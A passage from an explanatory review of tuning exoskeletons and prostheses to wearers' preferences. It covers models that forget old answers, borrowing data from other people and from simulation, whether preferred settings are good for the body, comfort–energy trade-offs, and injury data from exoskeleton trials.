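For a real wearer, it is not known in advance how much the preference landscapes for different conditions have in common. A tuning procedure could check how well the wearer's answers in one condition predict those in another before relying on them, but this requires collecting answers in both.

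### After the curls

In the elbow study, wearers preferred more torque with heavier loads, as one would expect. Doing curls also seemed to change their preferences. After 30 curls, the most preferred region had moved towards higher torque and an earlier start to the assistance at both the light and the heavy load. Someone with tired arms may well want more help, and sooner. An earlier result suggests that practice also makes people accept more torque.

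We can't separate these explanations because the conditions came in a fixed order, so participants had also had the most practice by the time they did 30 curls. No one measured how tired the curls made them, and the maps average the preferences of only six people. Researchers could run a stronger experiment by measuring the loss of force after the curls, then repeating the condition without curls after a long rest. If the preferred torque fell back, fatigue would be the likely cause, and if it stayed high, practice would be.

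The savings in exposures also come from a retrospective analysis. Baek and colleagues compared the models using answers they had already recorded, and no wearer walked or lifted with a setting that the shared model had chosen. The reference maps were only estimates of the wearers' true preferences. The nine participants were healthy and in their mid-twenties, so it is unknown whether preferences change as smoothly in older people or patients.

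### Letting old answers fade

Speed and load are easy to measure, but practice and fatigue are not, so a model may have to use time in their place. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, developed such a model for searches in general. At each step, the landscape keeps most of its old shape and takes on a little of a new, random one:

*u*ₜ₊₁ = √(1 − ε) *u*ₜ + √ε *g*ₜ₊₁

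The random landscape *g* is new at every step, and ε sets how fast preferences change. (This ε has nothing to do with the width of indifference in the formula for ties.) The square roots keep the overall spread of utilities constant. It follows that a setting's utility now and its utility Δ*t* steps ago have a correlation of

(1 − ε)^(Δ*t*/2)

With ε at 0.05, the correlation is 0.60 after 20 steps, or 15 minutes if each step is one 45-second comparison. In the earlier example, one answer raised the expected utility of a peak at 51% of the stride to 0.35. Without new answers, that estimate would fade to 0.21 over 20 steps, and the model would become less certain of it.

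Multiplying the time correlation by the kernel for settings gives a complete model. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization of the Thermodynamic Variational Objective (2020)* uses this model and learns the forgetting rate from the data. Some papers leave out the division by two. The same rate of 0.05 then leaves a correlation of 0.36 after 20 steps, so a rate can be copied from one paper to another only if both use the same formula.

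The alternative is to discard all earlier data at regular intervals and start again. Bogunovic and colleagues tested both methods on synthetic and real data. Gradual forgetting did better than regular resets, and both clearly beat a standard search that treated old and new data alike.

Giving older answers less weight suits practice better than fatigue. Practice mostly shifts preferences in one direction, so the older an answer is, the less it should count. But tired muscles recover, so after a long rest a wearer's preferences may be closer to those at the start of the session than to those just before the break. The formula still gives the oldest answers the least weight. Treating fatigue as a condition, as in the elbow study, would make more sense, but it requires a way to measure fatigue during the session.

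### Dynamic optimisation on simulated learners

Dynamic Bayesian optimisation searches using a time-varying model of this kind. *Using Dynamic Bayesian Optimization to Induce Desired Effects* (Kim, Chishty and Sergi, 2024) compared it with the standard method on simulated people whose responses to a device changed over time. After each exposure, the searches received a noisy measurement, of the kind a motion sensor might give, rather than a preference.

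In one simulation, the best value of the device's single parameter fell from about 13 to 5, and the search had to follow it. The dynamic method was consistently better after 11 to 13 exposures, not counting the first three. The other simulations used six models of how people learn movements, in which the response depends on what the person has felt before.

For two fast learners, the dynamic method's estimates of the best setting became reliably better after about 12 and 44 exposures. The settings it applied were not reliably better until about exposure 150, because it kept testing other settings to detect changes. For slow learners, it had no consistent advantage before exposure 150. For a person whose response never changed, the two methods performed equally well.

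Most preference searches on wearable devices use 20 to 40 exposures. Kim and colleagues note that fatigue limits this number, and their results show no advantage for the dynamic method at about 20 exposures, the length of the search on the Harvard hip suit. They recommend the method for responses that sensors can measure quickly, because those allow longer searches. They also warn that unpredictable settings can make people stiffen their joints, an effect the simulations did not include. Kim and Sergi developed the method further in *Validation of dynamic Bayesian optimization* (2026), which Baek and colleagues cite as a possible basis for adding change over time to their model.

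### The price of forgetting

The advantage takes so long to appear because a few contradictory answers could reflect either a real change in what the wearer wants or just noise, and the search needs many answers to tell which. If the model discounts old answers too slowly, it recommends a setting the wearer no longer wants. If it discounts them too quickly, it loses good evidence and treats ordinary mistakes as changes in preference.

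The cost of forgetting is easy to put a limit on. In the model of Bogunovic and colleagues, the evidence from an answer shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ε at each step. With ε at 0.05, the total is at most

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20

The model never holds more evidence than 20 fresh answers would provide, however long the session lasts. With ε at 0.20, the limit is five answers, which is very little for a device with four or six parameters. The wearer has to keep answering just to maintain that level of evidence.

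The replacement answers also come from a more tired wearer. If tiredness has doubled σ, it takes about four new answers to replace one given when rested. The algorithm can't go back for more of the earlier answers because, as *This Too Shall Pass* points out, a search of this kind can sample only the present moment.

To track changes that come with practice, it may therefore be better to spread the questions over several visits than to ask them all in one. At the start of each visit, the wearer could compare the old favourite three times with a version that has more torque. If the higher-torque version is now better by 0.25 and σ is 0.20, the wearer will choose it at least twice 97% of the time. At the end of a tiring session, with σ at 0.40, that falls to about 83%. If the old favourite wins, the earlier answers can stay in the model at nearly full weight, and the wearer can spend the rest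 of the visit practising.

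## Asking less by reusing other people's data and simulation

On a first visit, the wearer has no earlier preferred setting to start from, but the search can begin with what suited other people or what worked on a simulated body. The wearer's few answers then only have to correct that starting model. For example, researchers trained a Power Knee policy on one man and then used it as the starting point for three others. In a Gaussian process, the average utility of each setting across earlier wearers can replace the usual starting assumption that every setting has an expected utility of 0. The starting uncertainty should then reflect how much those wearers differed.

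The simplest version reuses only the results of earlier searches. In *Optimized hip–knee–ankle exoskeleton assistance at a range of walking speeds*, the second participant's search for the lowest energy use started from the first participant's best setting, and the third's started from the average of the first two. Timings carried over unchanged, but torques began at 75% of the earlier values, which is sensible because newcomers often find full torque too strong at first.

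A complete search records the settings that did badly as well as the one it ended on. One way to use these records is to keep a separate model for each earlier wearer and weight it by how well it predicts the newcomer's answers. Suppose one model gives each of the newcomer's first five answers a probability of 80%, and another gives each 50%. If the two models began with equal weight, the first now counts about ten times as much as the second. In their survey of exoskeleton assistance, Liu and colleagues treat transfer between people as one of two main ways to adapt a device to its wearer, the other being human-in-the-loop optimisation.

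### A ranking learned from earlier users

Ung Hee Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to rank ankle torque profiles before a new wearer has answered any questions. Their study, *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), tuned the usual four parameters of each profile. The training data came from the touch-grid experiment by Ingraham and colleagues, according to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*.

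An evolutionary algorithm first creates variations on profiles that earlier users liked. The network ranks these variations, and the exoskeleton runs the highest-ranked one. The wearer compares it with their previous choice and must pick one. The algorithm then creates new variations, and the cycle repeats.

Participants made up to 50 choices and could take as long as they wanted over each one. By the 45th, most were choosing the same profile repeatedly. The researchers then tested each final profile against ten random but plausible ones, and participants preferred the final profile 88% of the time on average. The university reported 14 participants, but the published data cover 13, with three runs each. Those data could be used to check whether each person's three runs ended at similar settings, since runs by the same person often did not in Taddei's knee study.

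The high score shows that the search found profiles people liked, but it doesn't show that the earlier users' data reduced the number of comparisons needed. Liu's hip search reached a similar score with fewer comparisons and no data from other people, though the two results are only roughly comparable because the devices, ranges and random profiles differed. A proper test would run Lee's search with and without the pre-trained network.

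There is also reason to expect a modest saving, because the touch grid changed only the size and timing of the peak torque. If the grid supplied all the training data, those data didn't show how quickly people like the torque to rise and fall, and that information had to come from the new wearers.

Lee's method has no hand-written reward, so wearers can prefer a profile for any reason, but the network's ranking determines which profiles they try.

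### Comparisons of energy use

In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* (Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022), a model compares two settings of an ankle exoskeleton and estimates which one requires less energy from the wearer. Nobody asked the wearers which setting they preferred, although Liu and colleagues list the method as preference learning in their study of six hip parameters.

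The two kinds of comparison are easy to confuse because they use the same mathematics. Slade's model uses the Bradley–Terry form with a linear score, but the score predicts low energy use instead of utility. It is a weighted sum of 64 numbers for each setting: the ankle's angle at 30 points of the stride, its speed at the same points, and the four torque parameters. The weights came from an earlier experiment in which ten people walked with about 3,600 settings while a mask measured their energy use. In each pair of settings, the one with lower measured energy use counted as better.

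For a new wearer, the exoskeleton runs eight settings and records how the ankle moves with each. The model compares every pair, and a setting's score is the sum of its probabilities of beating the other seven. CMA-ES then uses the ranking of these scores to choose the next eight settings.

Nine people completed both this sensor-based search and one that used a breathing mask. Both searches tried 64 settings, but other people's data let the sensor-based search spend only 30 seconds on each instead of two minutes, which cut the walking time from 128 minutes to 32. The two searches arrived at similar settings, with similar energy use.

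The model's weights show that one rule learned from the earlier group, that a later peak is better, accounted for about 60% of its discrimination between settings. This rule kept the peak close to the latest permitted time, 55% of the stride, which held the fall time at its minimum. Settings could differ between individuals mostly in peak torque and rise time. Ramella's linear score also favoured the edge of a range.

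The researchers also tested the method outdoors, where a portable exoskeleton tuned itself during an hour of walking in short bouts on a public pavement. Afterwards, ten people walked 9% faster than in normal shoes and used 17% less energy over a given distance. These benefits were about twice those of generic assistance that adjusted to walking speed. Some of the gap may not be due to personalisation, because the generic values came from treadmill walking and people ended up with larger torques outdoors. Slade and colleagues acknowledge that an average of the outdoor settings might have done better.

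The tuning was based on sensor data, without the wearers' opinions. Afterwards, six of the ten wearers said they would rather walk the course again with the exoskeleton than in normal shoes. All ten had at least eight hours' experience with powered ankle exoskeletons, so newcomers might have been less keen.

### A simulated walker in place of earlier wearers

Researchers can train a controller in simulation without collecting walking trials for it. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a hip exoskeleton controller on a musculoskeletal model, a simulated skeleton moved by simulated muscles. The controller then ran on a real exoskeleton without further training.

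*Experiment-free Reinforcement Learning Control of Hip Exoskeleton for Versatile Locomotion Assistance*, by Jiang (2025), who also worked on the 2024 study, reports that people walking at 1.25 metres per second immediately used 24.3% less energy with the exoskeleton than without it. The device weighs 3.2 kilograms and can apply 18 newton metres of torque. Slade's personalised ankle device saved 16% at the same speed. The two devices assist different joints, so we can't infer much from this comparison about the value of personalisation, but Jiang's result shows how good a common starting point can be.

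Le and colleagues point out that Luo's simulation produced a single controller without fitting it to individuals. Wearers only had to decide whether to use it.

### Timing from simulation, strength from the wearer

In a later study, *Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) learned the timing of a hip controller's torque in simulation and let wearers set the torque's strength by answering questions.

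The simulated person has 22 muscles and moves only forwards and backwards. The researchers first trained it to walk at 1.25 metres per second by imitating reference joint movements, then at speeds from 0.5 to 1.7 metres per second without a reference. They then trained three exoskeleton controllers, for steady walking, speeding up and slowing down, and combined them into one network. Its only inputs are the angle and speed of each hip, which two motion sensors provide.

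The hand-written reward has about ten terms. Some keep the simulated person at the right speed, and others discourage muscle effort, jerky torque, large joint forces and heavy footfalls. One term measures the help given to each leg:

α*uv* − β*u*² − λ max(0, |*u*| − δ)²

Here *u* is the torque as a share of the 12 newton metre maximum, *v* is the hip's scaled speed, and the Greek letters are constants that the researchers chose. The first part rewards torque in the direction the hip is moving, and the other two penalise large torques. For moderate torques, this term is greatest when *u* = α*v*/(2β), so by itself it would make the torque rise and fall with the hip's speed. The other terms alter that pattern, but the researchers had already written much of the torque's timing into the reward.

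The wearer's preferences set two numbers, the strengths of the backward and forward assistance. A Gaussian process estimates the utility of each setting from the wearer's answers, and each question compares the setting with the highest expected utility against one chosen by a confidence-bound rule. Six able-bodied people each made 30 comparisons. A comparison took 75 seconds, including short periods without assistance, so each person's search took about 38 minutes.

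That is a lot of questions for two parameters, given that Ingraham's participants set two on a touch grid in less than two minutes. Simulation reduced what the wearer had to decide, but it did not shorten the search in this experiment.

Tuning gave all six people more torque than the untuned controller did. The increase averaged 43% and ranged from about 5% to 85%. Part of the tuning therefore corrected a default that was too weak for everyone, and a stronger default would have needed fewer questions. The wide range suggests that people also differed in how much help they wanted. Li and colleagues judged the tuned settings by mechanical power and muscle activity, so it is unclear how reliably people would pick their own setting in a blind comparison.

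The exoskeleton delivered about 50% more helpful mechanical power after tuning, but muscle activity did not always fall. In several people, a hamstring muscle responded differently than it had in the simulation. The simulated gait only roughly matched human gait, with joint angles typically off by 17° at the speed for which it had a reference.

The timing transferred to some extent. When four people varied their speed freely, the torque worked against their movement less than it did with an older controller. But the questions cover only strength, so a wearer who wants help earlier cannot get it by answering them. Schäfer's participants chose widely different hip timings, although moderate shifts had no clear effect on their energy use. Fixing the timing in advance may therefore add little to the energy people use but still leave some of them with assistance that feels wrong.

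### Replaying a real person's steps

These simulations are weakest in how they model the person. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024) argue in *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction* that people often respond to robotic devices in ways that no model predicts accurately enough. Le and colleagues avoid part of this problem by replaying a recording of the actual wearer.

Three people with above-knee amputations each walked for three minutes on a powered knee and ankle with its standard controller, while sensors on the prosthesis recorded about 100 strides. A simulator replays the hip movement and ground forces, with small corrections to keep the foot at the right angle, and calculates only how the artificial knee and ankle would move under a different controller. Reinforcement learning then adjusts 24 coefficients, which set the stiffness, damping and rest angle of both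 joints throughout stance.

This works only if the wearer moves the thigh and foot in much the same way whatever the controller does. Le and colleagues tested that assumption by having each person walk with 25 controllers. Thigh and foot angles varied by 3% to 7% of their range, compared with 10% to 21% for the knee and ankle. The assumption therefore held reasonably well, but the test covered only level walking at 0.8 metres per second and did not include weeks of practice on each controller.

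Training took 16 to 29 hours of computing per person and replaced roughly as many hours of walking. The simulator's scores had correlations of at least 0.96 with scores on the real prosthesis. But about ten of the 25 controllers came from early or poor stages of training, and such a wide spread in quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. The result is better evidence that the simulator can identify bad controllers than that it can choose between good ones.

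The hand-written reward has four parts:

- The knee and ankle should follow the average angles of able-bodied people.
- The chosen stiffness, damping and rest angle should give normal torques if the joint moved normally. Without this part, the motor could learn to force the joint stiffly along the average curve.
- The torque should change smoothly.
- The damping should not become negative, because that would make the joint unstable.

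The best controllers scored 42% to 59% better on this reward than the standard controller. No controller was best for the knee, the ankle and the torques at once. For one participant, the controller with the highest total score halved the error in the ankle angle but made the knee slightly worse. The weights in the reward determined this trade-off, and the participant was not asked about it.

Le and colleagues call able-bodied gait a benchmark rather than an ideal for prosthesis users, and they leave user preference to future work. This matters because all ten of Alili's participants preferred a knee curve that differed from the normative one. In the workflow Le proposes, a prosthetist tries the top three to five controllers on the patient, which takes about three minutes. The patient could easily help choose, since a knockout between five controllers takes only four comparisons, but all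 the options would still be controllers that imitate able-bodied walking.

### When the borrowed model does not fit

Different groups of people can need different tuning. *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* tested older adults, who walked 8% faster and used 19% less energy with tuned assistance than with zero torque. Compared with younger people in earlier studies, they needed less torque, saved less energy and took longer to adapt. A model built from the younger group would probably have started them with too much torque.

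Borrowing data from a different group can also work. The man with an amputation who rejected his own tuned ankle setting ranked second a generic setting that *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* had based on averages from ankle exoskeletons.

The danger is that the borrowed model may be too certain. Suppose earlier users preferred a strong push to a weak one by 0.25 in utility, while a patient prefers the weak one by the same amount. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume these are the only two possible preferences.

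With σ at 0.20 and no ties, each answer in favour of the weak push multiplies the odds that this patient is different by about 8.5. If the model starts with a 95% probability that the patient resembles the earlier users, two such answers are enough to bring that probability below 50%. If it starts at 99.9%, this takes four more answers for the weak push than against it.

For a patient with σ at 0.40, each answer multiplies the odds by only 2.8, and the weak push needs a lead of seven answers. Because this patient will sometimes answer wrongly, reaching that lead takes about 15 questions on average. The patient in the earlier example, who could walk for 12 minutes, had time for only 13. The estimate of 15 also assumes that every question is about the same two pushes, whereas a real search has to cover the whole range.

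The search may also never test the settings that would expose the mistake. If the model predicts with little uncertainty that weak pushes are bad, a confidence-bound rule gives them hardly any bonus for uncertainty, and the wearer never feels one. Every comparison is then between two strong pushes, and the wearer's answers look consistent. Baek and colleagues found that sharing answers between dissimilar conditions made predictions worse, and the same can happen between dissimilar people.

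One safeguard is to use a few early questions to compare pairs of settings for which the borrowed model makes a firm prediction. Suppose it gives its predicted answer a 90% chance in each of six comparisons. If the model is right, the patient will contradict it three or more times in fewer than 2% of cases, so three contradictions are a strong warning. The drawback is that when the model is right, each of these answers provides only about half a bit of information. Open-ended comments could reduce the number of questions needed. For example, a patient who says that every push feels too strong rules out a whole region of settings at once.

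After such a warning, the search can widen the model's uncertainty or restart without the model. Borrowing data from similar people would be a better remedy. Slade and colleagues suggest developing assistance for each group of people with similar biomechanics and neurology, with new training data for each task. But Liu and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to collect large amounts of preference data in rehabilitation, so the patients who can answer the fewest questions also have the least data to borrow.

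## Whether the preferred setting is good for the body

Even with plenty of data from similar people, a reward model predicts only which settings the wearer will say they prefer. The setting it ranks highest may lose when the wearer compares it again, but ten more minutes of comparisons can expose that mistake. The wearer's preference may also change after months of use, and finding out whether it lasts takes weeks of wear. Even a setting the wearer still likes after months may be damaging a knee, and harm to a joint may take years to appear.

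### Luck in the best-looking setting

Suppose an algorithm estimates the utility of 20 equally good settings and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of 20 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.87, so the recommended setting appears, on average, 0.2 × 1.87, or about 0.37, better than it is. The average overestimate would be 0.23 with 5 settings and 0.50 with 100.

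The effect is smaller when settings differ in quality, as real ones do. If the true utilities also have a standard deviation of 0.2, the winner appears about 0.53 better than the average setting, and half of that difference is real. A Gaussian process corrects for much of the luck because it pulls uncertain estimates back towards the starting expectation. With exactly the right assumptions about noise and smoothness, its estimate for the winner would be right on average. But a model set to a σ of 0.20 will give too much weight to lucky answers from a tired wearer whose σ is 0.40.

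Experimenters can remove this bias by collecting new answers after the search has ended. In a blind re-test, the wearer compares the recommended setting with an alternative, such as the device's default, in random order and without knowing which is which. The luck that got the setting recommended doesn't affect the new answers. In the example with 20 equal settings, the winner would win only about half of its new comparisons. Experimenters must count only the new answers. If they re-test three finalists and report the best result, they reintroduce some of the bias.

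Re-testing does not correct for a lasting difference between what the wearer likes and what benefits them. If the 20 settings are equally good for the body, but the wearer's liking for each differs from its benefit by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, the favourite is again liked about 0.37 more than its benefit justifies. The wearer likes it just as much the next day, so every re-test confirms the choice, and only measuring the body could reveal the gap.

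### What went with a preferred ankle stiffness

Clites, Shepherd and colleagues looked for such measurements in *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* (2021). Seven people with below-knee amputations used a dial to set the stiffness of a prosthetic ankle as they walked on a treadmill. The dial turned endlessly and gave no reference point, so they had to go by feel. They searched for their preferred stiffness three times at each of three speeds: their comfortable speed, 30% slower and 30% faster.

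At least two days later, the participants walked at each speed on five stiffnesses, from 30% below their average preferred stiffness to 30% above it. The researchers measured energy use and the motion and forces of both legs. Only one of 25 gait measures had a peak or low point within 10% of the preferred stiffness. That measure, the difference in angle between the prosthetic and intact ankles while the feet were on the ground, was smallest about 7% below the preferred stiffness, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% below to 4% above. The result remained significant after correction for testing 25 measures. The pattern disappeared when the researchers scaled stiffness by body weight, a major factor in how prosthetists choose a foot.

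Energy use did not change measurably with ankle stiffness, so it provided no evidence for or against the participants' choices. In a separate ten-metre test, people walked more slowly when the ankle was softer than they preferred, but not when it was stiffer.

Clites and colleagues find the ankle result encouraging because earlier research links uneven walking after an amputation to knee arthritis. But the preferred stiffness evened out the ankles' motion but not the forces on the legs. The mismatch between the torques at the two ankles rose or fell steadily with stiffness, and the mismatch between the knees showed no clear trend. The participants were active walkers who had spent only 10 to 15 minutes getting used to the ankle. The researchers left long-term health effects to future studies.

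### Preferences after a week at home

A wearer's preference can stay the same throughout a session and change later. One man in the ankle trials by Welker and colleagues came to dislike a setting he had chosen. Bartlett, Moores and colleagues (2025), in *The Footropter*, describe a prosthetic foot whose stiffness a prosthetist can change with hand tools while the patient wears it. They built it to give patients more say, but they warn that repeatable preferences may not last beyond one visit or benefit the patient in the long term. In a systematic review, Wanamaker (2016) cautions that clinicians can make the wrong decision when patients have too little time to get used to a prosthesis. The decision matters because patients typically try only one foot and then wear it for years.

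Longer trials usually compare whole devices rather than settings. In *Toward evidence-based prescription of prosthetic ankle-foot devices* (Maikos, Sidiropoulos and colleagues, 2026), 91 people with below-knee amputations wore three types of prosthetic foot for a week each: a springy foot without an ankle joint, one with a joint, and a powered one. Among the 29 people whose gait was analysed, the powered foot brought walking closest to that of people without an impairment. Questionnaire scores were better for the unpowered feet, and performance tests such as a six-minute walk showed no clear difference.

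We can't yet conclude that people prefer what is worse for them. The springy foot was the model that 87% of the participants already used, so familiarity may have raised its scores. A more normal gait also doesn't prove that a foot is healthier for someone with an amputation.

Satisfaction matched performance in a smaller trial of prosthetic knees. Ten people with above-knee amputations took three knees home for about a week each (Herrin, Kestur and colleagues, 2025, *Toward personalizing prosthesis prescription*). They were more satisfied with the C-Leg, which controls the joint's resistance, than with Össur's Power Knee, and walked 12% faster on it over two minutes. Familiarity could again have contributed, since six of the ten already wore a version of the C-Leg. For 10 of the 12 outcomes, the knee that was best for the group was not the best for everyone.

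A current trial tests more directly whether first impressions last. In *Assessing the effects of prosthetic foot stiffness and foot preference on stability*, Ho, Halsne and colleagues (2025) plan to recruit 60 people with below-knee amputations, who will try three feet briefly in the laboratory and then wear each for a week at home. The researchers will check whether the laboratory sessions predict later preference, stability and confidence in balance. *A patient-centered ‘test-drive’ strategy for ankle-foot orthosis prescription* describes a similar trial of ankle braces, in which participants use each brace daily for two weeks.

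### Harms that a short comparison can miss

The setting that wearers rate highest may not be the one that most reduces a joint's work. An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics*, tested a hip exoskeleton that estimates the wearer's own hip torque and adds a fifth of it after a delay. Eight healthy people walked for six minutes with each of five delays, on level ground and on ramps. On level ground and uphill, the work done by the hip itself fell most with the shortest delay, 40 milliseconds. But the average rating, which combined comfort and perceived benefit, was highest at 250 milliseconds on level ground and 180 uphill.

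The ratings varied so much between people that these peaks could be due to chance. An and colleagues estimate that it would take about 15 to 30 participants to assess the ratings and the differences between tasks reliably. They recommend using preference alongside physical measurements, not in place of them. Their own measurements are also limited, because less muscular work does not necessarily mean less force on the cartilage. There is no evidence on arthritis in long-term exoskeleton users.

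Wearers can feel a device pressing on their skin and still accept it in return for help. In *Toward Context-Aware Exoskeleton Assistance* (2025), people lifting with a back exoskeleton reported that strong support pressed on their thighs and shoulders and made bending harder, but they still tended to prefer it for heavy loads. People with reduced feeling, which is common in diabetes, may not notice the pressure until it has damaged the skin. In the trial by Maikos and colleagues, vascular disease or diabetes had led to 36% of the amputations. No preference-tuning study appears to have tracked skin damage over time.

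A setting may seem fine during the test but overload the intact leg in daily life. In *Interactions Between Transfemoral Amputees and a Powered Knee Prosthesis During Load Carriage* (Brandt, Wen and colleagues, 2017), an expert tuned a powered knee twice for each of five people, once with a weighted backpack and once without. When they carried the backpack on the setting tuned without it, the prosthetic knee went an average of 3° past straight, and they spent slightly longer on the intact leg. They also rated their exertion at 5, compared with 4 on the setting tuned with the backpack.

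Without the backpack, both settings felt equally tiring, but steps were more even with the setting tuned for the load (21% asymmetry instead of 24%). Asking people without a backpack which setting was less tiring would have missed both this difference and the problem under load. Uneven loading can contribute to joint damage over many years, but Brandt and colleagues measured only short walks.

More than half of people with a lower-limb prosthesis fall at least once a year, according to research cited by Ho and colleagues. They point out that a more stable foot may return less energy, so a setting that feels lively on a flat treadmill could be a poor choice on rough ground. The ten people in the knee trial by Herrin and colleagues reported 10 falls in 228 days of use at home, or about one every 23 days. At that rate, an hour-long comparison would rarely include a fall, and a study would need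 more than 500 days of wear on each of two settings to have a good chance of detecting that one doubled the risk. Balance tests can serve as a proxy for falls, but a wearer's preference has not been shown to do so.

A setting that does more of the work may feel easiest and also give the muscles less to do. That may be welcome for someone lifting boxes all day, but it could slow the recovery of someone relearning to walk after a stroke. Studies of preference tuning do not seem to have tested this by measuring strength and unassisted walking before and after months of use.

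### Tuning for comfort and energy together

Preference and physical benefit can also agree. People who tuned their own hip assistance saved energy, and in the six-parameter study by Liu and colleagues, the preferred settings cut energy use outdoors by 4.5% compared with wearing no exoskeleton. When the two conflict, one option is to measure both and look for the best compromises. Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026) did this for comfort and energy use in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*.

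The simplest way to combine two goals is to give each a fixed weight and add the weighted scores, as in the earlier search for walking speed and energy economy in older adults. Someone must decide before the search how much each goal matters, and the search yields a single setting. It can also overlook good compromises. In an invented example, comfort and energy saving are each scored from 0 to 1. Setting A scores 1 for comfort and 0 for energy saving, setting C scores the reverse, and setting B scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, B always totals 0.4 and at least one of A and C totals 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights selects B, even though it is more comfortable than C and saves more energy than A.

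Janwani and colleagues instead look for the Pareto set, which contains every setting that no other setting beats on one goal while at least matching it on the other. A, B and C all belong to it. A separate Gaussian process predicts each goal, and before each exposure the algorithm draws new random weights *w*. It scores a setting with

score = min(*w*₁*u*₁, *w*₂*u*₂) + 0.05(*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂)

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the scaled results for comfort and energy. With equal weights, B scores 0.22 and A and C score 0.025 each, because the first term depends on the weaker result. The algorithm picks the setting with the highest expected improvement in this score. Changing the weights each time spreads the search over different compromises.

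Three people in their twenties tested the method on a hip exoskeleton that adds torque in proportion to the wearer's own. The search tuned that proportion from 0 to 30%, separately for bending and straightening the hip, and also tuned a delay of up to 375 milliseconds. Each person tried 24 settings for three minutes each, the first three chosen at random. A mask measured their energy use. They could rate their comfort from 1 to 5 once a minute, because people in pilot tests had often changed their minds during a trial.

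To validate the model, the researchers had participants walk for five minutes with each of six settings in random order. Three came from the predicted Pareto set, one from each end and one from between them, and three came from the set the model predicted to be worst. On a chart of comfort against energy use, the Pareto settings covered three to eight times as much area as the others. The model also correctly predicted which of two Pareto settings would be more comfortable, or use less energy, in 17 of 18 cases, which guessing would match about once in 3,600 attempts.

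These were new measurements of settings that the search had not tried, so lucky readings during the search could not have inflated the result. But the predicted worst settings were easy to beat. The test did not include a default setting or one tuned for a single goal, so the advantage over simpler tuning is unknown.

The method reduced three parameters to a single line of compromises between comfort and energy use, which a wearer could explore with one slider. This line differed between people. One newcomer was most comfortable with no torque but used the least energy with almost the maximum help in bending the hip. The other newcomer also found low torque most comfortable. The only participant with experience of the device found strong torque both comfortable and efficient. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but Poggensee and Collins's participants also grew comfortable with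 torque that had at first felt too strong, so practice may remove part of the conflict.

In simulations, Janwani and colleagues compared their Bayesian method with a genetic algorithm used for the same purpose in an earlier exoskeleton study. The genetic algorithm keeps the best settings from each batch and recombines them. It has no model of measurement noise, so a setting that did well by luck can survive from batch to batch. The Bayesian method came closer to the true Pareto set with fewer exposures at every noise level. But it took up to about 100 exposures to settle, and the human participants had only 24.

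Comfort and energy use don't account for falls or for harm to the joints and skin. The simulations handled up to five goals, but on a real wearer each extra goal needs its own measurement, and a larger set of compromises is harder to choose from. For some harms, a limit would make more sense than a compromise. For example, the search could exclude every setting that exceeds a safe socket pressure and let the wearer choose among the rest. This requires knowing the limit, and Clites and colleagues point out that the ideal value is unknown for many gait measures, such as peak knee torque.

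### Whose judgement should count

One reason to treat preference as the goal is that the wearer has to live with the device. A prosthetic foot that performs well in a laboratory does no good if its owner stops wearing it. The US defence research programme CDMRP (2019) also reports that patients who take part in medical decisions tend to have better outcomes. And there is no scientific answer to how much comfort a wearer should give up for a more even stride.

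The argument for having clinicians check the wearer's choice is that people cannot weigh a harm they do not feel. But the clinician's judgment has to be better than the wearer's preference, and a judgment based on watching someone walk may not be. In *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, Shepherd and Rouse (2020) had seven people with below-knee amputations walk three times on each of 13 ankle stiffnesses while prosthetists watched from the side. After each walk, the wearer and the prosthetists separately noted whether they wanted the ankle stiffer or softer.

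On average, the prosthetists wanted an ankle 26% stiffer than the wearers did. They were also much less consistent. Wearers would ask for a softer ankle 84% of the time when it was 5.6% stiffer than their ideal, but prosthetists reached that rate only when it was 23% stiffer than theirs. Shepherd and Rouse stress that nobody knows whose choice was better for the wearer. Clites and colleagues found that the two ankles moved most alike slightly below the wearer's preferred stiffness, but that people walked at least as fast above it, so their results do not settle the question either.

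When wearers and prosthetists then chose a stiffness together, neither side consistently got its preferred setting. One wearer with very consistent preferences moved towards the prosthetist's choice, partly because the wearer thought the prosthetist might know what was best in the long term. Wearers would have better reason to trust that judgment if the prosthetist measured joint load or socket pressure as well as watching the gait.

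Clinicians should therefore rely mainly on the wearer's judgement for effects the wearer can feel soon, such as comfort and effort, and on measurements for damage that is slow, rare or painless. A clinic could rule out settings where measurements show a problem, let the patient choose among the rest, and repeat both steps after several weeks at home. A patient might reasonably choose the more comfortable of two settings even if it puts more load on the other knee, but they need to know about the extra load first.

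## Keeping the search safe, and the rules for devices that learn

A search for the right setting can injure the wearer, because the algorithm learns by trying settings whose effects it cannot yet predict. The man who stumbled twice while an algorithm tuned his Power Knee was able-bodied and wore a harness, but many people who need these devices fall easily or have fragile bones.

### Falls, fractures and damaged skin

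The *TPLC* database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists 17 reports of problems with powered exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025, 12 of them from the last two years. Six mention a bone fracture, two a limb fracture and one a hip fracture, although one report can appear under several headings. The database does not show how many people used exoskeletons, so it gives no injury rate, and the recent rise may simply reflect wider use.

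Trials give a better idea of the risk. Spungen, Dematt and colleagues (2024), in *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, studied 161 people with spinal cord injuries and assigned about half of them to use an exoskeleton at home for four months. They excluded people with very low bone density or an earlier leg fracture. Eleven fractures occurred, nine of them unrelated to the exoskeleton. The other two were heel fractures found when participants first stood and stepped in the device, without a fall. X-rays suggested that the bones may already have been cracked. The researchers then added foot X-rays to their screening and saw no more fractures from the exoskeleton.

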